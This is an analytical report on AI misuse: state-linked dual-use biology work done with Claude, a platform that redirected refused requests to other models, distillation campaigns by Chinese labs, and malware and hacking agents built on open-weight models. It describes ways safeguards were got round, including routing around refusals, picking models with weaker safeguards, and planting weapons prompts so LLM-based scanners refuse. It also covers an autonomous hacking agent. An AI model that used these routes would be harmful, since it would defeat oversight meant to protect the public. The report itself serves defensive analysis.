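| Research | Who seemed to be behind it | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists planning work at a military research institute | Editing of later research documents | The original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution, in a country Anthropic does not serve | Help with planning, data analysis and writing | Use of the stronger models, according to Anthropic |
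| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | A reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Nothing |
| Toxins from venomous animals | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones | Very little |
| Redesign of various toxins | A researcher in a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Very little |

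Claude probably contributed most to the orthopoxvirus application. The customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model than the one in the bird flu case, and had a full draft in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

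The classifiers let the application through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The same findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. An hour is very fast for a grant application, but Anthropic does not report whether this one was good or won funding.

The two toxin projects also had mostly medical aims, including new painkillers and antidepressants. But the venom catalogue covered toxins that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain, and export controls apply to some of the toxins involved. In the other project, the researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

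Anthropic's classifiers hardly interfered with either toxin project because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. They can't distinguish whether an expert's new molecule will become a medicine or a poison, which the expert may not know yet.

### A platform that sent refused requests elsewhere

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with the chikungunya grant application. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

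The request would normally have gone through a platform that provided Claude to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic kept no record of conversations on the service the platform used. It seems to have seen the application only because it arrived by another route.

The platform's developer knew that Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service so that biology requests went to more permissive models without reaching Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which is probably how Anthropic found out.

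Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not name the competitor's model or say whether the model answered. A closed model's provider may have records and can investigate, but if the platform ran an open-weight model on its own machines, there is nobody to notify. In either case, Anthropic could no longer see the requests that had worried it most.

Anthropic blocked the requests connected with the original application, but the research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the scientists had gone beyond a proposal. Some news coverage wrongly suggested that Anthropic had stopped the researchers. Anthropic counts the case as evidence that its classifiers work well, which is fair for the application but overstates their success with the project as a whole.

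### A researcher on the weakest models

The bird flu case worried Anthropic because the virus could become more dangerous. Related strains have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how such viruses adapt to mammals and why they cause severe disease beyond the lungs and airways.

Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4, and then with Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4. Neither model can do expert-level biology, and Anthropic judged most of the help to be clerical. The plan was at a very early stage, but the researcher's data suggested the group had real virus samples.

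Anthropic concludes that the safeguards on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones. This is plausible, but Anthropic describes no attempt to use a stronger model, and the researcher may have preferred a cheaper one. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards both limited the help the researcher received and kept the researcher on a service where Anthropic could eventually find the work.

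This arrangement depends on the researcher having no better alternative. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a test of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. So from June 2026, a scientist limited to Haiku 4.5 could probably have downloaded a more capable model that would answer the same questions.

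### How experts read the cases

Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are doing significant dual-use work and routinely bypass its controls to use its models. It does not present them as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. As Gounder notes, Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many were dual use.

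This search is a useful check on the five cases, which Anthropic chose because they were worrying. Even among users linked to institutions Anthropic distrusts, most were doing normal research. But the search covered only people whose affiliations Anthropic had worked out and whose conversations it could read, so the 35 projects are a minimum, and the projects it missed may be less harmless.

Two former officials who read the report before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the report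 as real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to create dangerous pathogens.

Both went further than Anthropic. Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens currently threaten health in parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

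To judge a project, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. He accepted that hidden access can indicate a secret programme, but it can also mean scientists want the best tools for their careers. An expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already get.

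Koblentz has the stronger argument on the published evidence. Anthropic bars whole countries, so even a vaccine scientist in one of them has to break its rules to use Claude. A disguised location is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme. The military institute is more worrying, but one affiliation isn't enough to settle the question. Outside experts can't make the checks Koblentz listed because Anthropic withheld the names, although the authorities that received its findings may be able to.

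Anthropic's five cases involve trained scientists, some with laboratories and state funding, so they also have little bearing on the fear that AI will help people without scientific training. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled people and states.

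### Reports about ChatGPT users

Evidence about less skilled users has come from journalists. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based partly on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of these questions were about poisons.

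ChatGPT answered some questions at a level a high-school student could follow, and experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but, according to the *Journal*, did not notify the authorities. OpenAI replied that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 high-risk that summer because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

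These accounts contain much less detail about individual users than Anthropic's do. Someone who asks about a poison may be planning a murder, writing a novel or testing the chatbot, and a count of hundreds doesn't distinguish between these cases. The public also learned of the questions roughly a year after they were asked. By then GLM-5.2 was available and was probably at least as good at biology as GPT-5 had been in summer 2025.

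Outside tests can't fill this gap. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such tests can show what a model will tell an expert, but only the provider can find out who else is asking it such questions.

### Trusted access and what providers would stop seeing

Anthropic concludes from the orthopoxvirus and toxin cases that a classifier can't allow all the beneficial research while blocking the harmful kind. It now believes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is a trusted-access programme. In such a programme, the provider checks who users are and where they work before giving them access, and keeps enough data to notice misuse later.

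OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply with details of their work and intended use, and offers separate access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls, among other things, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

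NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary on OpenAI's biological safeguards from a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks how the company will vet researchers and how quickly it can catch misuse. Vetting would be difficult in cases like Anthropic's, because a scientist with a real post and a credible project can have an employer with a secret purpose. In a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but said the "more serious bad news" was that no US government policy requires AI models to be assessed for biological risks at this level.

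Weber wants to go further and deny researchers from Russia, China and North Korea any access to such models. This would reduce the help a weapons programme could get from the best closed models. It would also give the other scientists in those countries, probably the great majority, a stronger reason to use open-weight models.

Anthropic would then lose information that is hard to get elsewhere. It learned from a grant application what a military institute hoped to study, probably long before any results would have appeared in a journal. In the fifth case, an official who obtained the quarterly reports would have found only vague descriptions, while Anthropic could see more of the work behind them. If the researcher had used a downloaded model, the drafts and the instruction to keep them vague would have stayed on the laboratory's own computers.

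Governments could still look at publications, funding records and equipment purchases. But publications appear late, and a secret programme may not publish at all. Anthropic wants to keep these researchers away from its strongest models, but it also values what it learns when they use Claude. It does not discuss how much less it would learn if it kept them away.

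## Campaigns to copy frontier models by distillation

Chinese AI companies also reach Claude through resellers. Some train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique known as distillation. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so a provider that can see which abilities they are copying may learn what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

### How distillation works

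In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose the student often gets this question wrong: if a ticket costs €40 after a 20% discount, what was the full price? The student adds 20% to €40 and answers €48. The teacher's output shows that €40 is 80% of the full price, so the full price is €40 divided by 0.8, or €50.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. After the words "the full price is 40", the student might give "times" a probability of 85% and "divided" only 10%. If the teacher wrote "divided", training adjusts the student's parameters to make that word more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave the teacher's word, which is 2.3 at 10% and about 0.1 at 90%. One question would teach the student little, but after training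 on thousands of similar ones, it can solve problems that the teacher never answered.

The student learns more from the explanation than from the bare answer of €50. Distillers therefore especially want a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google and Anthropic normally show users only a summary of this text. The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a problem, and training then makes the student more likely to repeat what scored well.

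AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google offers its cloud customers a service for doing so. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a large, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission, typically through networks of fake accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* says the rules against it come from providers' terms of service rather than copyright law. The article quotes Erik Cambria, an AI professor in Singapore, who called the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry". The boundary is probably blurry for a developer who trains on a few thousand answers from a paid account, but much less so for a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names.

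### The February disclosures

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts targeting Gemini's reasoning across many kinds of task. Google thought the people behind it wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It did not name those responsible, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, not to the state-backed hackers it tracks. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, according to the legal and security site Lawfare.

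Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies that had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot made 3.4 million. Both were trying to copy Claude's abilities in coding and using tools.

DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers or write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably training its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

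Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Anthropic could therefore tell in advance that MiniMax's next model would be built for agentic coding. This would have been easy to predict anyway, because nearly every AI developer wanted a better coding agent.

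### Larger campaigns by September

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's threat report of 10 September gave much higher figures and covered seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
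|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | Kimi | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | GLM | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active for the full three months. Alibaba's total is five times the figure in the June letter. Alibaba's traffic may have risen sharply after the letter, or Anthropic may not have linked some earlier accounts to Alibaba until later.

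Many of these exchanges did not produce new training material. Z.ai made over three million exchanges in ten days of June and used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training software.

Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of Kimi or DeepSeek. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Anthropic therefore briefly saw how some people were using what they thought were Chinese models. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Another was handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry and exposed working passwords to one of its databases.

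The two remaining companies in the report, SenseTime and MiniMax, got material from the reseller market. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company, probably to collect its customers' exchanges with American models. A provider learns much less from this kind of distillation, because it sees customers asking ordinary questions. It can't tell which developer will train on the answers or which abilities that developer wants.

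### The replies from China, and the evidence

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. It described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

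The Chinese government rejected the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

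Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry says, but that doesn't address the accusations about fake accounts or about sending customers' private data to another company without telling them.

The state-run Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the article appeared. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation in September.

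Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account metadata and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published the data.

On 30 September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in accusing Moonshot, saying that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models on a large scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). But OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a competitor, and the government agencies may have relied partly on the companies' evidence. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that one reason for the February disclosures was to build a case against selling more chips to China. Anthropic made that case openly in its post, arguing that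 distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some researchers saw no evidence for American claims about Kimi K3 and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report offers evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but does not show how much those answers contributed to K3.

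### Z.ai's search for hacking skills

The Z.ai case is the best test of whether distillation can serve as a warning, because Z.ai sought a specific and dangerous ability. Anthropic found that before the release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's researchers had used public lists of software flaws to create practice hacking problems. Anthropic calls the company by its Chinese name, Zhipu.

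The researchers first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking than Anthropic's other models, and the safeguards made the results so much worse that the researchers gave up on it. They then had another American company's top model solve the problems, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its solutions. Anthropic observed that the researchers chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

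Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable but did not stop the campaign. Anthropic did not name the other company. The government advisory lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among Z.ai's targets, but a different model may have been used for the hacking problems.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, but its download page shows about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

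The table gives hacking scores from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the document published with the weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (% of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: progress in exploiting flaws (average score on 41 tasks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: working attacks within six hours (out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

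GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws. It improved most at exploiting them, but still produced about half as many working attacks on ExploitGym as Fable 5. These are Z.ai's own measurements, but the October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks broadly supports them. The same skills are useful for defence, and Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel.

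Anthropic had evidence that Z.ai's staff were looking for hacking skills, and the next GLM model was indeed much better at hacking. But Anthropic published the case 13 days after the weights came out, when anyone could already test the model. Z.ai had warned the public in its own announcement almost four weeks earlier. Anthropic may have told governments or other companies sooner, but its report gives no date.

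Earlier publication would have helped defenders only a little. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, so defenders had good reason to expect a stronger successor. Anthropic could have added that Z.ai was deliberately working on hacking ability, which might have prepared defenders for a larger jump.

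The improvement also doesn't prove that copying worked. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected as the company expanded the later stages of training. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* explains that the company trained the model for longer in more varied software environments, and that a model that can debug complex code may also be able to find weaknesses in it. But Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise hacking tasks.

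The model card attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches an existing base model particular skills. Both distilled answers and Z.ai's own practice tasks would normally be used at this stage. The scores don't show which of them produced the gains, and Z.ai may well have used both.

### Abilities without safeguards

Anthropic argues that distillation passes on a model's abilities but not its safeguards. It reports, without giving figures, that in its own experiments a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model learning general reasoning, which is useful for almost any task.

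If Anthropic is right, distillation campaigns are a poor guide to which abilities will spread. A developer that copied only coding exchanges could end up with a model that was also better at biology, even though the provider's logs showed nothing about biology.

Safeguard classifiers run on the provider's servers, so a student model can't acquire them from Claude's answers. It could learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data included refusals, but a developer that wants useful answers will probably discard them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in an April memo, writing that distillation lets developers deliberately strip out security measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

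Outside tests are consistent with weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting simulated attacks. But these results don't show that distillation caused the weakness, because a developer that had never copied another company's model could also release one that rarely refuses. A company accused of distillation can also add its own protections, as Moonshot said it did by reducing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. There seems to be no independent study of whether safeguards survive distillation.

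### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. The American agencies call it the core of how Chinese companies build models, and Anthropic wrote in February that these companies' rapid progress depends on it "in significant part". Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which could help explain why Chinese models were catching up so fast. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

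In his memo, Kratsios described the copies as cheaper models that lack the full abilities of the originals. He also argued that their abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The number of exchanges Anthropic's report attributes to each company doesn't match the quality of its models very well. Anthropic attributed about 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Z.ai, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on all eight tests for which Z.ai's model card lists a score for every model. Z.ai ran some of these tests itself, and Anthropic counted Z.ai's exchanges over a much shorter period. Z.ai may also have chosen its questions better or copied more from other companies. But if the number of copied answers were the main reason for a model's success,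 Qwen should have been well ahead.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. The accused companies could run this test but have little reason to publish what they find. Anthropic says it has found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve coding and reasoning. If it published the measurements, outsiders could at least judge how large the gains are.

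Better defences provide a rougher test of how much open-weight developers depend on distillation. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to copy when it released Fable 5.1. If open-weight developers depended heavily on fresh answers from the best closed models, they should then have started to fall behind. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's score on a general index about two months later. Moonshot may have trained it on answers it had collected earlier or on answers from other companies' models, so any effect of the new defences might appear only in later releases.

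## How misuse comes to light when no provider is watching

People who misuse an open-weight model still leave evidence on victims' computers, on their own servers and with the companies that rent them computing power. Security firms find this evidence by taking malware apart, investigating break-ins, setting up decoy servers and scanning the internet. They usually learn less about each attacker than a provider would from its logs.

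### Two malicious programs and the models they called

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two malicious programs that queried a language model while running. PROMPTFLUX used Google's own Gemini, and PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, experimental malware. Its author had written a module called "Thinking Robot" to request new code from Gemini that would evade antivirus software. Another version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But the author had disabled the function that updated the program's code, and Google found that the malware could not yet break into anything.

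PROMPTSTEAL, which Trend Micro called LAMEHUG, was already in use against Ukraine. Google attributes it to APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim typed requests for pictures, it queried Qwen for Windows commands that would list the computer's hardware and network details and copy the user's documents into one folder. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

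Google could act against PROMPTFLUX directly because the program contained a key for Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the program, then used the case to improve its classifiers and train Gemini to refuse similar requests.

Alibaba had no such control over PROMPTSTEAL. The program sent its requests to Hugging Face, which hosts open models and lets customers use them through an API. Hugging Face could therefore log the requests and cancel the access tokens, which Google thinks the hackers had probably stolen. Cancelling the tokens might have stopped the copies already on victims' computers. But APT28 could have sent out a new version that used another token or host, or called a copy of Qwen on its own server.

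Both programs also contained their prompts. Anyone who obtains a copy of PROMPTSTEAL can read its prompts and see which model it used, so for this kind of malware a sample can replace part of a provider's log. The sample doesn't show how many computers sent requests or what else the hackers asked the model to do.

Providers can also have trouble cutting off malware that uses closed models. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program discovered by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its Gemini key remotely, without reinstalling the program. Another program, QUIETVAULT, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed to search for passwords, so a provider that receives those requests would see the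 victim's account rather than the hacker's.

### An exploit with signs of AI authorship

The May report also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Well-known criminals were planning to use this one to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

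The exploit let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google judged from the code that the criminals had used AI. The script had neat help menus, many textbook-style explanations, and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Researchers normally assign such a score when they report a flaw, so a hacker who wanted to keep this one secret had no reason to include it.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google had high confidence that AI helped with both. It pointed out that the flaw was a logic error, in which a developer had built in an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Language models are better at noticing such conflicts than conventional testing tools, which mostly look for crashes and unsafe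 handling of input, but skilled people can notice them too.

Google did not identify the model but did not think it was Gemini, so we can't tell from this case whether open-weight models were good enough for this work in May 2026. If the criminals used another company's closed model, that company might still have the conversations.

Evidence of this kind also depends on careless hackers. Russia-linked hackers attacked Ukrainian organisations with the program CANFAIL, which still contained an AI model's comments explaining that certain blocks of code were unused. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, probably to hide the harmful code among harmless instructions. AI use is harder to detect when hackers delete the comments and tidy up the code, so counts of AI-written malware are probably too low.

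Some criminals also try to stop defenders' AI from reading their code. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The criminals probably hoped that a security scanner built on a language model would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code further down.

### Open models on other people's computers

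Google's next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, came out on 8 September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspected UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, of installing open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into. This would keep the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial APIs and let it use its victims' computing power.

When no provider is watching, the victim has the best chance of noticing misuse. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) advises organisations to investigate any new cloud server, or any sudden use of the graphics processors that run AI models, if they can't trace it to an approved project. This is difficult for the universities and medical centres that UNC6508 targets, because their researchers already use a lot of computing power. In earlier intrusions, the group stayed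 inside some research networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. If investigators take that long to find a model, evidence of its use will come too late to serve as a warning.

Hackers can also use a model that someone else has left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from its own computer, but changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that just over 30% were in China.

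Many of these servers were online only briefly. The scans found 36% of them just once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Nearly half could call tools, so the model could potentially run code or use other software. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters. They were probably too small for a long break-in, but were about the size of the Llama model that a group, probably Chinese, had used to monitor social media.

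The scans show which models were available to strangers, but not what anyone did with them. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, though the scans could detect such instructions only on servers that revealed them. Some owners may have wanted to write violent fiction or test a model's limits. A spy agency that runs a model on a closed network won't appear in the scans, so the figure of 175,000 mainly measures how many people set up Ollama carelessly.

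Decoy servers reveal more about what attackers want. Zenity Labs set up servers that looked like badly protected AI systems and recorded what strangers sent to them. In March 2026, three users tried to connect the decoys to hacking or reverse-engineering software.

| Date | Software that contacted the decoy | What the requests revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | HexStrike AI, which connects a model to hacking tools | Definitions of 150 tools, but no target |
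| 19 March | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its usual instructions replaced | Orders not to object to reverse engineering, and the GitHub name of the likely user |
| 20 March | Strix, an agent for testing security | A 140,000-character prompt that named a French auction site as the target |

Zenity could read all this because the servers it imitated keep no memory between requests, so the user's software has to send the agent's instructions, list of tools and earlier conversation every time. The owner of a decoy therefore sees much the same information as a model provider, but only for as long as the visitor keeps trying. Zenity blocked the attempt against the auction site, but the person behind it could have moved to one of the many real servers that nobody was monitoring.

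Three cases are too few to show a trend, and decoys attract only people willing to use a stranger's computer. Security professionals also use Strix and HexStrike for legal tests. The Strix prompt included a claim of full authorisation to test the site, but someone with real permission would be unlikely to send a client's details through an unknown server. The Codex user ran OpenAI's software but sent requests to Zenity's decoy, so OpenAI probably could not see them.

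### A hacker's agent publishes its own files

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got a much fuller view of one hacker by luck. The hacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, sent orders over Telegram to an agent that ran on DeepSeek. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder, which exposed his or her target lists, attack programs, API keys and session logs on the public internet.

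In one log from 7 May 2026, the agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 copies online. One was vulnerable, but its settings prevented the attack. The agent decided that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten types of software and chose n8n, which businesses use to automate routine tasks. One reason was that an attack program for n8n was popular on GitHub.

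A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack also required a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent could not find one.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* states that the operator sent one instruction and walked away. In its report, which RSOC dates to 30 July, Unit 42 wrote more cautiously that it could not recover any instructions after the first.

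The hacker did more damage by hand than with the agent, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and running commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a data-analysis program. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding, because it would have broken into targets with weaker settings. That may be true, but the agent had plenty of targets to choose from and didn't get into any of them.

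The model in this case was open-weight, but the hacker's agent used it through DeepSeek's own API instead of running a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen the whole attack and closed the account. Unit 42 does not mention any action by DeepSeek. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused some requests and that it had already disabled an account probably linked to the campaign. The hacker had also set up Anthropic's Claude Code but seems to have used it only to test the connection.

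Hosting companies can only partly replace a provider's view of misuse. A company that runs the model for its customers can log their prompts, but that helps only if it looks for misuse and is willing to act on it or tell others. A cloud company that only rents out machines can usually see payments and heavy GPU use, but not what customers ask the model.

AI agents may leave investigators more written evidence than human hackers do, because they work from written instructions and often keep notes. In the September report, Google's investigators described a criminal campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker had built the system behind it from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. CyberInsider reports that Google also found an open server running a hacking platform called Recon. It contained the agents' instruction files and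 later a dashboard for organising more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

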